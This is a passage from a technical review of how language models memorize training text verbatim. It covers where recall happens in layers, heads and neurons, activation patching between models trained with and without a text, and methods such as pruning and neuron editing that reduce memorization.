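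The recollected group also has a survivorship bias, because it includes only rare passages that the finished model can reproduce and excludes any that later updates overwrote. Most rare text seems vulnerable to overwriting. In the OLMo 2 experiment, documents inserted once near the start of the last pretraining stage lost about four fifths of their peak likelihood gain.

Many recollected passages may not have needed their exact copies. On average, the model was predicting them better than the controls by update 1,000. One pass over the corpus takes about 95,000 updates, so even a passage with five copies had only about a 5 percent chance of having appeared by then. The early difference must come mostly from passages that are easier to predict or have near-copies elsewhere. Liu and colleagues showed that models can complete some texts word for word without having trained on an exact copy.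 A passage with either advantage needs few exact copies, whether or not other updates weaken the model's memory of it.

The differences in self-alignment are hard to interpret as well. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, a passage's own update points along its gradient, so self-alignment would be 1 for every passage, memorized or not. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by a measure of that weight's recent gradients, which changes the update's direction. Values between 0.18 and 0.4 therefore largely reflect how much this rescaling distorts each passage's gradient. Alignment also doesn't measure the size of an update, and recited passages had the smallest updates of the four groups. Their higher self-alignment alone doesn't show that another copy would lower their loss more.

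Inserted text would allow a better test, in which researchers randomly assign different numbers of copies to similar passages and measure how strongly other text opposes each one. If the opposition grew with the number of copies, it would largely result from duplication. If it varied between passages with the same number of copies and predicted which of them the model failed to retain, the overwriting explanation would be much stronger.

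### How realistic the simulated updates are

The simulated updates include only the current batch, so their largest omission is momentum. At Pythia's setting of 0.9, the current batch has only a tenth of the weight in the running average once training is under way, and earlier batches have the rest. When *ExPLAIND* applied the method to EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the influence of momentum changed sign from one measured step to the next. Leaving momentum out could therefore distort the estimate for a particular update.

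Momentum may matter less over a whole run. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured finished models' loss on each training batch and plotted it against when the model had seen that batch. Turning momentum off hardly changed the shape of the curve, which depended mainly on the learning-rate schedule and on how quickly weight decay shrinks old updates. But predictions based on these two factors alone overestimated how well the models retained early batches, so Bergsma and colleagues added a term for updates that lose their effect as later training moves the weights. The need for this term is consistent with overwriting.

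AdamW's rescaling is a smaller problem. Eichin and colleagues estimated the missing values from 256 separate sequences and expect an error of about 4 percent in the updates if the gradient noise is roughly normal.

Using a few checkpoints to represent a long run is riskier, especially early on. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, tested a related shortcut on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. They calculated how far each training example moved the weights toward their final values, first using the weights at every update and then using only saved checkpoints. The two results correlated at 0.62 between updates 1,000 and 2,000, and at 0.95 between updates 100,000 and 101,000. The shortcut was less reliable in the earlier period, when, according to Eichin and colleagues, much of the memorization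 takes place.

The sample is also small, and some of its labels are uncertain. Eichin and colleagues took the memorized passages from an existing list but could not reproduce 10 to 20 percent of them exactly. They attribute this to small numerical differences between computers, because only a few tokens differed.

### Comparison with retraining

Dividing up the loss accounts for one training run, but whether a passage needs its copies to be memorized depends on what would happen in a run without some of them. *ExPLAIND* tested whether its scores could predict the outputs of small image classifiers retrained on random parts of their data. For classifiers of cats and dogs, the predictions correlated with the actual results at only 0.06. Two established attribution methods, TracIn and TRAK, did no better, at 0.05.

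Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of missing copies by retraining, in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo 1.3B in 1,000 runs, each on a random half of 1,500 question-answer pairs. Of these pairs, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 were in groups of five that shared a question and had answers differing by one or two tokens.

| Type of record | Fall in loss from including the record | Similarity of the model's answer to the original |
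|---|---|---|
| Unique | 1.410 | 0.070 |
| With near-copies | 0.495 | 0.363 |

Similarity here is the BLEU score, which measures overlapping word sequences from 0 to 1. Removing one record from a group made little difference because the others taught the model nearly the same answer, but the whole group together made the answer much easier to extract. The small effect of removing one record is compatible with the high self-alignment of recited passages, since alignment measures the direction of a copy's update, not whether another copy could replace it.

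Influence functions estimate the effect of retraining a model without retraining it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used them to find the training sequences that most influenced a model's output of famous passages. The top results always contained the exact passage. But the paper searched only sequences with similar words, so the test shows that the method can recognize obvious copies, not that it could find them in a whole corpus.

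### Lower layers and MLPs

An influence is also the sum of contributions from the model's layers. In the 1-billion-parameter model, memorized passages were most sensitive to changes in the lower layers, and their self-alignment was highest there too. Among the layer types, the MLPs contributed the most, about twice as much for memorized passages as for the controls.

Gradients from other text worked against the recited passages mainly in the first four layers. Eichin and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model keeps losing and restoring its memory of these passages there. The evidence is indirect, because a gradient shows where changing the weights would affect the loss, but recall of a passage can depend on weights that don't store its wording.

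### Predicting memorization early

If these measurements reflect how memorization develops, they should help predict which passages a model will memorize. Eichin and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to separate the 64 memorized passages from the 64 controls, using measurements from one checkpoint at a time, and tested it on passages left out of its training. At update 10,000, 7 percent of the way through Pythia's training, the classifier was 75.0 percent accurate with the gradient measurements alone, 84.4 percent with the passage's loss alone, and 90.6 percent with both.

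The improvement over loss alone was 8 of the 128 passages. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, it was 14 passages, from 77.3 to 88.3 percent. Larger models predict the control passages better, so loss alone is less useful for telling the groups apart. Sensitivity and alignment with other text added the most information beyond the loss, while self-alignment added little.

These accuracies would not carry over to a whole corpus, where memorized passages are a small minority. If 1 passage in 100 were memorized and the classifier made errors at the same rate for both kinds, about nine in ten of the passages it flagged would be false alarms. The classifier also needs a partly trained version of the model itself. Predicting which sequences a large model will memorize is harder without training that model, and Biderman and colleagues consider this problem unsolved.

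### Removing memorized text

Eichin and colleagues also tested whether the weights they had identified matter for recall. They scored each weight by how much updates from the memorized passages had lowered the loss through it, summed over all checkpoints up to a chosen point. They then set the highest-scoring weights in the finished model to zero. They left out the embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens, because removing those damaged predictions of the control passages as quickly as it removed memorization.

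In the 1-billion-parameter model, when the researchers used scores from the first 2,000 updates to remove 1 in 5,000 of the remaining weights, nearly all the memorized passages could no longer be extracted. With scores from later in training, removing 1 in 50,000, or at most about 20,000 weights, had the same effect. The smaller removals raised the loss on control passages by less than 0.1 nats per token, which lowers a typical token's probability by up to 10 percent. The largest removals made the model's predictions worse in general.

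The effect on other abilities is largely unknown, because the researchers tested control text but not knowledge or reasoning. They also chose the weights using the same 64 passages on which they tested the removal, so the result doesn't show whether other memorized text would disappear too. A passage stops being extractable as soon as one of its 32 tokens changes, even if the weights still hold most of it.

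Removing a single attention head in the first layer had a similar effect, leaving only five recited passages and one recollected passage extractable, but it raised the loss on control text by about 0.25 nats per token. The same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more. A single head is unlikely to store the wording of dozens of unrelated passages, so it more likely supplies contextual information that later layers need to recognize them, as attention does in the associative-memory account. Most of the weights selected in the main intervention were also in attention layers, although the passages' own updates aligned most strongly in the MLPs. The removal experiments therefore identify weights that recall depends on, which may not be the weights that store the text.

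## Comparing the internals of models trained with and without a text

Comparing a model trained on a passage with a control model trained without it makes it easier to tell weights that store the passage from weights that only help recall it. If both models start from the same checkpoint, differences between their internal states on the same prompt come almost entirely from the inserted text.

Starting both models from the same checkpoint also lets researchers copy an internal state from the treated model into the control model and test whether the control model then produces the memorized text. The copied state is usable because, after a short period of separate training, the two models still represent information along largely the same directions in the residual stream. Models with different random starting weights can represent the same information along different directions, so a vector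 copied from one would usually be useless in the other.

Huang and colleagues described this method in 2024, using pairs of models from their insertion experiments. They ran most of their tests of model internals on the Pythia model with 160 million parameters and 12 layers.

### Replacing parts of the prompt

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from another run to test what it causes. Huang and colleagues first patched within the treated model, to find out which memorized tokens depend on the prompt:

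1. They prompted the model with the start of an inserted text that it could continue word for word.
2. They picked a token in the continuation and gave the model the prompt plus the continuation up to that token.
3. At one prompt token and one layer, they replaced the residual stream with the one the model computes at the same place for a random passage from the Pile.
4. They let the remaining layers run as usual and checked whether the model still predicted the memorized token.
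5. They repeated this for every prompt token and layer.

The dependency score of a memorized token reflects the location where patching does the most damage:

dependency score = 1 − lowest share of patches at any one location that leave the prediction intact

If patching a person's name at layer 5 leaves the prediction intact in 20 percent of trials, and patching anywhere else leaves it intact in at least 60 percent, the score is 0.8. A score near 0 means that no single patch to the prompt changes the prediction in more than a few trials. The first token of the continuation always scores 1, because the model predicts it directly from the last layer's state at the last prompt token.

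Huang and colleagues tested 50 inserted sequences, some with their tokens shuffled. Later tokens in the continuation were less likely to depend on the prompt. Tokens that didn't depend on the prompt often followed from nearby words. For example, a direct object depended on the verb before it, and a closing parenthesis on the opening one. In sequences without a clear structure, memorized tokens depended on more of the prompt, especially its rarer tokens.

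When a token did depend on the prompt, the dependency usually extended to the middle layers. States in those layers tend to represent features more abstract than the exact word, so Huang and colleagues conclude that abstract states trigger memorized text. They found a similar pattern in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, using 50 passages it had memorized in ordinary training.

Tests with reworded prompts support the same conclusion. The larger model still completed the first sentence of *Harry Potter* when the prompt began with "Mr and Mrs Weasley, residing at four Privet Drive" instead of the Dursleys at number four. With "Mr and Mrs Kingsley", it instead wrote about the birth of a baby boy. But the book's first sentence is so famous that the training data probably contain parodies and other variants of it, so this example is weaker evidence than inserted text would be.

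### Memory and ordinary prediction

Huang and colleagues suggest that the model memorizes only some of the tokens and fills in the rest through ordinary language modelling. A low dependency score alone doesn't establish this. When the model predicts the thirtieth token of the continuation, it already has 29 earlier tokens of the memorized passage, and it can use these to retrieve the next one from memory just as it can use the prompt.

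In a second experiment with 120 memorized sequences, the control model, which had not trained on the inserted text, correctly predicted about a quarter of the memorized tokens. The share was probably higher for natural text, because some of the sequences were shuffled and therefore hard to predict.

Counting correct predictions treats each token as either memorized or not, but memory can also make a fairly likely token more likely. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) measured the size of this effect. For each token, they took the log-probability under the model they were studying and subtracted the log-probability under a reference model with less exposure to the text. In "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models give "is" a high probability, so nearly all the difference comes from the digits.

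Training on a text affects some tokens more than others. Across twelve combinations of models and datasets, the 10 percent of tokens that gained the most accounted for 30 to 89 percent of the total gain, though 47 to 94 percent of tokens gained at least a little.

They also tested the measure on pairs of models trained with and without particular texts. The differences between two 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models predicted which tokens gained most from being in the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. The trained model's confidence scored only 0.48, so a high probability alone can't identify the memorized tokens.

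### Copying states into the control model

In the cross-model test, Huang and colleagues gave both models the same prompt and copied internal states at the prompt's tokens from the model trained on the text into the control model. They counted only memorized tokens that the control model couldn't predict without the copied states.

Copying the last layer's state from the model trained on the text into the control model made the control model produce the next memorized token in 85 percent of cases. This mainly confirms that the two models' states are compatible, since only a final rescaling and the output matrix come after that layer.

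Patches could make the control model produce one or two memorized tokens, but the success rate for four tokens was close to zero. This failure is unavoidable when patching the last layer, because no attention head reads that layer's output when the model processes later tokens. Heads do read states from earlier layers, so if those states contained the whole passage, patching them should have produced more of it.

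The prompt's states therefore don't hold the passage in a form that the control model can simply read out. The treated model apparently retrieves the passage piece by piece, using its weights again at each token. This shows that retrieval is spread over the tokens of the text. It doesn't show whether storage is spread over the weights, because a model could use the same few weights at every step.

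### The reuse ratio

Huang and colleagues then asked how much of the retrieval requires weights that had trained on the inserted text. They tested the attention and MLP components of each layer separately. For an MLP, they compared three patches. In all three, the control model receives the residual stream from the layer below and the attention output from the treated model. The patches differ only in what happens at the MLP, as in this example with invented success rates:

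| MLP used | Input to the MLP | Next memorized token produced |
|---|---|---|
| Control model's | Control model's | 10% |
| Control model's | Treated model's | 34% |
| Treated model's | Treated model's | 50% |

The ratio R compares the improvement from the second patch with the improvement from the third:

R = (34 − 10) / (50 − 10) = 60%

The treated model's MLP adds 40 percentage points. The control model's MLP, which never trained on the inserted text, adds 24 points when it receives the same input. R, the ratio of the control contribution to the treated one, is therefore 60 percent. If the control MLP added only 12 points, R would be 30 percent, and most of the treated MLP's contribution would depend on what it had learned from the text.

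In the experiment, R was above 50 percent for most attention and MLP layers. It was around 30 percent for a few of the lower ones, namely the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and the attention in layers 1 and 4, counting from 0. Huang and colleagues think these components probably store memorized information. They cite *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024), which used gradients and also found that lower layers are important.

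Huang and colleagues interpret the high ratios elsewhere as evidence that recall relies heavily on general language modelling. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the memory itself is spread over all the layers. The treated model's input to an upper layer may already contain what lower layers retrieved, in which case the control model's MLP only has to process it further. We would also expect low ratios in a few lower layers and high ones above if those lower layers stored most of the text.

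The two models are also very similar because their separate training corresponded to at most about 2,000 of Pythia's 143,000 updates, so most components should behave alike in both. R describes only the next token and becomes unreliable for components that contribute little.

### Training with frozen components

In a different test, Huang and colleagues examined which weights have to change for a model to memorize a text. They started from the 160-million-parameter model at update 80,000 and trained it on inserted sequences, changing either all the weights, only the MLPs, or only the attention heads.

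Neither partly frozen model memorized the sequences when they appeared once in every 50,000 training examples. When they appeared once in every 10,000, the model with frozen attention reproduced 40 tokens on average, about 80 percent as many as the model in which all weights could change. It could therefore reuse most of the attention it had learned from ordinary text. Nguyen and colleagues similarly found that their models could store random strings after attention was frozen.

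The evidence does not establish that MLPs are strictly necessary for verbatim memorization, as Huang and colleagues also conclude. The MLPs contain 35 percent of this model's weights and the attention heads only 17 percent, so the model with frozen MLPs had half as many weights for storing text. When Borec and colleagues trained only attention heads, their model still memorized most of the frequently repeated texts, so attention can evidently store text if training changes it enough.

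The copies were also far denser than in ordinary pretraining. Each example had 256 tokens, so one copy in 10,000 examples is about 390 copies per billion tokens, roughly 150 times the density of Hubble's most repeated texts in the smaller corpus. Even the lower rate, at which both partly frozen models failed, was about 30 times Hubble's density. In more realistic training, a model may need to change both components to memorize a passage.

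### Moving single facts

An inserted fact is easier than a passage to move between models, because the first token of the answer may be enough to identify it. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) continued training four language models on biographies of invented people. For 1,000 of these people, the data contained a pair of biographies that disagreed about one detail, such as the person's university. The control models trained on only one of each pair.

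Pham and colleagues then took prompts where the treated model gave the answer that the control model had never seen. They copied the control model's attention outputs into the treated model and counted how often it switched to the other answer. Using the control model as the source let them keep the prompt the same. Patching within one model would have required a prompt about someone else with the same university, and differences between the two people could have affected the result.

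| Model | Best single attention layer | 30 heads chosen per person | Heads important for at least half the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters | 21% | 68% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 62% | 81% | 47% |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 67% | 98% | 33% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 59% | 92% | 52% |

A layer in these models has 25 to 32 heads, so the first two columns compare similar numbers of heads. Heads selected from several layers worked better than any one layer. The last column shows that only some of the important heads are the same for different people. Using fewer heads explains part of the drop in that column, especially for GPT-2 XL, where only five heads passed the test. But Llama and Qwen3 still did much worse with 27 and 24 heads, nearly as many as in the second column.

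The patch only has to change which of two already learned facts the treated model outputs, which is much easier than supplying a new one. Most of the important heads were in the last few layers, and Pham and colleagues didn't patch any MLPs, so these heads may carry facts that earlier MLPs retrieved.

Success was also lower, between 35 and 61 percent, when they inserted conflicting versions of real-world facts and patched 30 heads. The models had probably seen many of the real facts in their original training, which made the control models a less clean comparison.

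### Representation or readout

Training on a text can raise its likelihood in two ways. It can add information about the text to the model's internal states, or it can make the model use information that was already there. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, measured these separately, with two scores for each layer:

- **Decodable information** is how well a linear probe, trained for the purpose, can predict the next token of the text from the residual stream.
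- **Used information** is how well the model's own output matrix predicts the same token when applied directly to that layer, a technique called the logit lens.

Both scores give the improvement in nats over a baseline that uses only token frequencies. If the first score is high and the second low, the state contains information that the model isn't yet using for its prediction.

Dai and colleagues had no control model trained on other text. They compared the change in each score on texts in the training set with the change on held-out texts, much as Lesci and colleagues did with Pythia. In one experiment, they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on 64 mathematics problems, mixed with others, and held out 64 more. The table shows how much more the scores changed in deep layers for the trained problems than for the held-out ones:

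| Training method | Decodable information (nats) | Used information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on the solutions | +0.042 | +0.182 |
| Reinforcement learning on the final answers | +0.002 | +0.028 |

Fine-tuning thus affected both, but mainly the information the model used. Reinforcement learning had little effect on either, probably because the reward depended only on the final answer, not on the wording of the solution. Reinforcement learning still widened the gap in accuracy between trained and held-out problems from 0.9 to 8.2 percentage points, which a test based on likelihood would have missed.

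In another experiment, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned a model on solutions to competition problems and then rewarded it for reconstructing them. The reward training changed used information at the final layer by 0.18 to 0.20 nats more favourably for the trained texts than for held-out ones, but changed decodable information almost equally for both. Further training can therefore bring out what a model has already memorized without adding to it. This may also explain why part of the likelihood gain in OLMo 2 disappeared after fine-tuning and returned during preference optimization, without any new copies of the text.

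They then copied states between the original and trained models in both directions. The effect specific to trained texts emerged between layers 8 and 20 for one set of problems. For the other set, they could show only that it emerged after layer 8.

The evidence that the information probes can decode stayed the same is weaker than the evidence that the information the model uses changed. A linear probe can miss information that the state encodes nonlinearly, and these probes had little training data. The smaller problem set had only 16 trained and 16 held-out problems in each sample.

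### The case for distributed storage

The strongest argument for distributed storage is that several different tests failed to find a memorized text in one place. No single state in the prompt determines the whole continuation, and no patch transfers more than a token or two. Most layers of a control model, which never trained on the text, can perform much of the computation needed to recall it. Even a single fact is easier to change through heads in several layers than through one layer. Huang and colleagues conclude that memorization is intertwined with a model's general abilities, so removing it without damaging the model will be very difficult. They also found that altered prompts could often recover the text after unlearning.

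The associative-memory account gives a reason to expect this. Training on a copy of a text changes every weight matrix that contributes to the prediction, and similar texts use overlapping keys. A model that can already predict most of a passage therefore has little need to store the rest separately.

But a memory can draw on general abilities and still be removable. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 addition problems, 5 percent of which had a wrong answer. The model first learned to add, giving the correct sum even for those problems, and later memorized the wrong answers. Its middle layers still computed many of the correct sums, but the last layer replaced them with the memorized answers.

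Du and colleagues used a checkpoint from before this change as the control. For 3536 + 4028, where the model had memorized 6108 instead of 7564, the most influential neuron's activation had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. The same neuron behaved much as before on other problems. When they copied MLP activations from the earlier checkpoint into the finished model, it lost most of the memorized answers but added new numbers correctly. The memory depended on several parts of the problem at once, but this patching could remove it with little damage. It is unknown whether this holds for long passages in a large model.

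### What patching can't establish

Redundancy can make an important component look irrelevant. Suppose two attention heads each carry Dora Sloan's university to the last token. Replacing either head's output alone leaves the answer unchanged, so neither head would appear to matter if they were tested one at a time. The dependency score also patches one location at a time, so it may overstate how many memorized tokens are independent of the prompt. Replacing all the prompt's states at once would help show whether it does.

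In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) found redundancy of this kind. They fine-tuned four models on invented facts about which actors had appeared together in films, then ran the original models with the fine-tuned weights swapped in only at selected tokens. Using the fine-tuned weights at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer nearly matched full fine-tuning. In some cases, either place alone was enough. Using them everywhere else recovered almost nothing.

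Nief and colleagues swapped weights because an activation patch overwrites everything the model has computed up to that point. If patching a layer restores a fact, the layer may have retrieved the fact or passed it on from earlier layers. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly argues that activation patching shows where information takes effect during a run, but that finding its source requires tests on the weights.

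A patched model can also behave unlike either of the models it combines. In an experiment unrelated to memorization, *Represented but misread* (2026) copied states from a fine-tuned model into its base model. Doing so at one layer moved the base model's score to −0.48, far beyond the fine-tuned model's −0.04. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends combining patching with other tests, such as removing the same component, patching in unrelated states and trying new prompts.

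Model size is a further limit. Huang and colleagues ran the cross-model and frozen-component tests only on models with 160 million parameters, and Pham and colleagues used models with at most 4 billion. Larger models might spread a memory over more components or have room to keep it more separate. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) also cautions that larger models may distribute memorization differently.

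The Hubble pairs would allow a test at 8 billion parameters, but no published study appears to have used them for patching or probing. Wei and colleagues designed the models with such work in mind, keeping the input embeddings separate from the output matrix to support methods like the logit lens. Because they assigned copy counts at random, researchers could check whether the memory of a text involves more components after 256 copies than after 16. However, Wei and colleagues trained the two models in each pair separately from the start rather than branching them from a late checkpoint. The models' internal states may differ too much to exchange, so researchers would first have to repeat the last-layer check that succeeded in 85 percent of cases for Pythia.

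## Locating stored text in heads, neurons and weights

Huang and colleagues concluded from their paired models that no small part of a model holds a memorized text. Other researchers accept that many components take part in recall, but argue that a few matter far more than the rest, so changing those few could remove a text and leave the model otherwise intact. Their main evidence is that altering a tiny, chosen fraction of a model's weights or neurons stops it from reproducing a text, while altering a random fraction of the same size does almost nothing.

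This evidence can mean several things. Suppose a change to the model stops it from naming Dora Sloan's university. The change may have erased the link between her and the university from the weights. It may instead have disabled a head that carries her name to the last token, so the model can't retrieve the link even though the weights still hold it. Or it may have suppressed the answer by lowering its probability in the last layers, after the model had retrieved it. The output is the same in each case, but only erasing the link removes the text from the model.

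### Lower layers and a memorization head

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) looked for where GPT-Neo 125M, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, stores memorized paragraphs. They selected 442 training passages that the model continued exactly for 50 tokens, and 12,422 on which it made its first mistake within about 10 tokens. They calculated gradients of the loss for samples of both groups. The gradients were larger overall for the passages the model had not memorized, because it predicted those less well. For memorized passages, more of the gradient was in the lower layers.

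To find weights that matter specifically for memorized text, the researchers used an objective that raises the model's loss on memorized passages while preserving its predictions for other passages. The largest gradients were in head 2 of layer 1, counting from 0. This head attends mostly to rare words, such as "Washington" or "Subscribe", and successful recall can depend on them. In one passage, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the continuation, shortened the correct output by 45 tokens.

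Stoehr and colleagues then fine-tuned only the 0.1 percent of weights with the largest gradients, about 85,000, for ten updates. This disrupted the memorized passages more than fine-tuning all the weights did, and changed the model's other outputs less. Fine-tuning a random 0.1 percent did not work.

Like the first-layer head that Eichin and colleagues removed, this head may help the model recognize passages without storing their wording. Stoehr and colleagues themselves describe memorization as spread across several layers, and they identified other components when they used activation patching.

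The head's importance may also depend on the choice of passages. *Guess or Recall?* reports that 54 percent of them were code, whose strict syntax makes a continuation easier to guess. The paper's classifiers identify kinds of memorization from attention patterns. In Pythia 12B, the most informative patterns were around layer 6 for text that a model can largely guess from the prompt, and in the last layer for other memorized text. However, the model may not need these patterns to recall the text.

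### Writing text into known weights

Ordinary training changes nearly all the weights at every update, so nobody knows which of them hold a given text. A search method can name a set of neurons, but researchers have no correct answer to compare it with. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, created one with a test they call INJ, for injection:

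1. They took a sentence about something that became known only after the model's training, such as a definition of the Gamma variant of the coronavirus.
2. They chose 0.1 or 1 percent of the model's MLP neurons at random.
3. They trained only the output vectors of these neurons, the values in the associative-memory account, until the model had memorized the sentence. All other weights stayed frozen.
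4. They applied a search method to the model and counted how many of the trained neurons it found.

They repeated this for 156 sentences, each time with a fresh copy of the model. Because only the chosen output vectors changed, whatever the model learned from the sentence must be in those vectors.

All five search methods did far better than chance. The best one, Hard Concrete, learns to switch off as many neurons as possible while the model still reproduces the sentence. When researchers trained the sentence into 0.1 percent of neurons and the method selected 0.5 percent, it found over 80 percent of the trained neurons in three of four models, compared with 0.5 percent for a random selection. But at least four fifths of the neurons it selected were wrong, because it selected five times as many as the researchers had trained.

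INJ shows that search methods can find a concentrated memory, but not that ordinary training produces one, since the experimenters forced the text into a few neurons. All the methods found a larger share of the trained neurons when the text was in 0.1 percent of neurons than when it was in 1 percent, so they may do even worse on text that pretraining has spread over every layer. They also search only MLP neurons and would miss anything stored in attention heads.

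*LACUNA* (2026) applies the same idea to unlearning, the attempt to remove particular text from a trained model. It divides invented personal profiles into six groups and trains a model on them so that each group changes only its own set of weights. Researchers can then check whether an unlearning method changes the weights that hold a profile or only other weights that prevent the model from producing it.

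### Switching off neurons

Chang and colleagues' other test, DEL (for deletion), uses text that a model memorized in pretraining. They applied the same search methods, switched off the selected neurons, and measured how many tokens the model still predicted correctly in the target text and in the other memorized texts in their collection. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after they switched off 0.5 percent of neurons. Integrated gradients uses gradients to score each neuron separately.

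| Model | Search method | Target text | Other memorized texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters | Hard Concrete | −57.1 | −4.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | Integrated gradients | −40.8 | −3.4 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | Hard Concrete | −57.7 | −14.7 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | Integrated gradients | −32.3 | −4.9 |

Switching off random neurons changed accuracy by at most half a point, so the selected neurons matter for the target. They also matter for other texts. Switching off the neurons selected by Hard Concrete reduced accuracy on the target twelve times as much as on other texts in GPT-2 XL, but only four times as much in Pythia.

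The damage in GPT-2 XL was often greatest for similar texts. Switching off the neurons for one mailing address also made the model worse at other addresses, and the same happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The search may have picked neurons used for a whole type of text, or the model may store related texts in the same neurons. Chang and colleagues point out that many web pages quote several of these literary works together.

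They also tested whether the memory was in a single layer. Using integrated gradients, they selected about 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL, either spread over nearly all layers or in one layer. Switching off the spread-out neurons damaged the memory of the target text more than switching off neurons in any single layer, except for layer 1. Switching off neurons in layer 1 badly damaged the memory of the other texts as well, so that layer probably does general processing used to recall all of them.

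### Circuits that start and continue a passage

Circuit discovery looks for the components that produce a chosen behaviour and the connections between them. It treats a model as a network in which each edge carries the output of one head or MLP layer to a later one. A circuit is the smallest set of edges that accounts for the behaviour. To find it, researchers take pairs of prompts that lead to different outputs, estimate how much the output for one prompt would change if an edge carried its value from the other, and keep the edges with the largest effects.

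*Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* applied this to Wikipedia passages that GPT-Neo 125M had memorized. The researchers shortened each prompt until the model no longer followed the memorized text. For example, after an opening that describes Kim Woon-sung as a South Korean fencer, the memorized text has a full stop, but the model prefers "who". They then looked for two circuits:

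- **Starting a passage:** They paired the shortened prompt with a similar one from text the model had not memorized, such as a sentence about a South Korean sprinter, after which it does predict a full stop.
- **Continuing a passage:** They used the shortened prompt twice, followed once by the memorized token and once by the token the model preferred.

A circuit had to account for at least 85 percent of the difference between the paired prompts. The starting circuit needed 141 of the model's roughly 32,500 edges, and the smallest continuing circuit needed only 14.

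The researchers then tried each circuit on the other task. When they replaced the values in the starting circuit while the model was continuing memorized passages, the model's accuracy on the next memorized token fell from 97 to 13 percent, about as low as with the paired prompt itself. A circuit that can start a passage can therefore also control whether the model continues it. But the 14-edge continuing circuit accounted for only 41 percent of the difference on the starting task and did not make the memorized token more likely. Size alone doesn't explain this, because a continuing circuit with 141 edges still reached only 73 percent.

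One hypothesis is that a small trigger circuit controls when the model uses memorized text, while the text itself is spread more widely through the model. If so, the trigger is easy to disrupt, but disrupting it leaves the text in the weights.

The evidence for a trigger is limited. When the researchers replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of values from the paired prompts, the circuits no longer accounted for the model's behaviour. The continuing circuit may also be small because its paired prompts differ only in the last token. Edges that carry that token's identity could be enough to change the next prediction, wherever the passage is stored.

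The circuits were better at blocking memorized text than at producing it. On GitHub code, the continuing circuit cut accuracy on memorized tokens from 78 to 10 percent, even though the researchers had found it using Wikipedia. When they used it to produce memorized text, accuracy rose only from 10 to 13 percent. A single wrong token is enough to break recall, but producing a passage requires information specific to that passage.

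### Removing attention heads

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, reduced memorization without searching for memorized text. They trained an on-off switch for every attention head to turn off as many heads as possible without making the model worse at predicting Wikipedia articles. They then counted how many memorized passages the model still completed exactly, using 32-token prompts and 32-token continuations.

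| Model | Heads removed | Passages still completed | Perplexity on Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None of 1,200 | 5,540 | 10.08 |
| GPT-2 XL | 729 chosen | 473 | 9.16 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | None of 1,024 | 20,000 | 7.56 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 396 chosen | 2,875 | 7.32 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 396 at random | 4,326 | 18.30 |

Removing random heads also eliminated most of the memorized passages, but it badly damaged ordinary prediction. Choosing the heads carefully therefore mainly protects the model's other abilities and doesn't identify where the passages are. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro used a different benchmark to choose heads, they got a different set, and removing those also reduced memorization substantially. They conclude that memorization is distributed across the attention heads.

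Much of the memorized information may survive pruning. In Pythia, 14 percent of the passages remained extractable, about the share we would expect if each of the 32 tokens independently had a 94 percent chance of still ranking first. GPT-2 XL also appears to retain some memory. Before pruning, the score of its top token exceeded that of its second choice by 7.68 on memorized text (odds of about 2,200 to 1). After pruning, the gap was 3.86 (about 47 to 1), still larger than the gap of 1.76 on other text (about 6 to 1).

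Pruning's effect on other abilities is mostly unknown, because the tests covered only the two language-modelling benchmarks used to choose the heads. The pruned models may have lower perplexity because pruning specialized them for Wikipedia, rather than because they improved in general. Their knowledge and reasoning could have suffered without affecting perplexity.

### Editing what neurons write

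Switching off a neuron removes everything it contributes, which can include its effects on many unrelated predictions. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the neuron's output vector, which changes the tokens the neuron makes more likely.

For a chosen token in a memorized continuation, they look for MLP neurons that contribute to its prediction. They then calculate the change to each output vector that comes closest to lowering this token's score by a set amount without affecting any other token. The two goals usually conflict, because tokens share directions in the residual stream. If a neuron originally favours the token, its contribution to the token's score becomes

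new contribution = original contribution × (1 − 21c)

where c is the share of the requested change that the edit can achieve for that token. The number 21 comes from how strong a change they request. If c is 0.02, the neuron keeps 58 percent of its contribution. If c is 0.10, the result is −110 percent, so the neuron now works against the token. The sign changes at c = 1/21, or about 0.048. When they edited each passage at a single position, all 28 passages with a typical c below 0.05 remained recoverable, compared with 43 percent of those with a c of at least 0.20.

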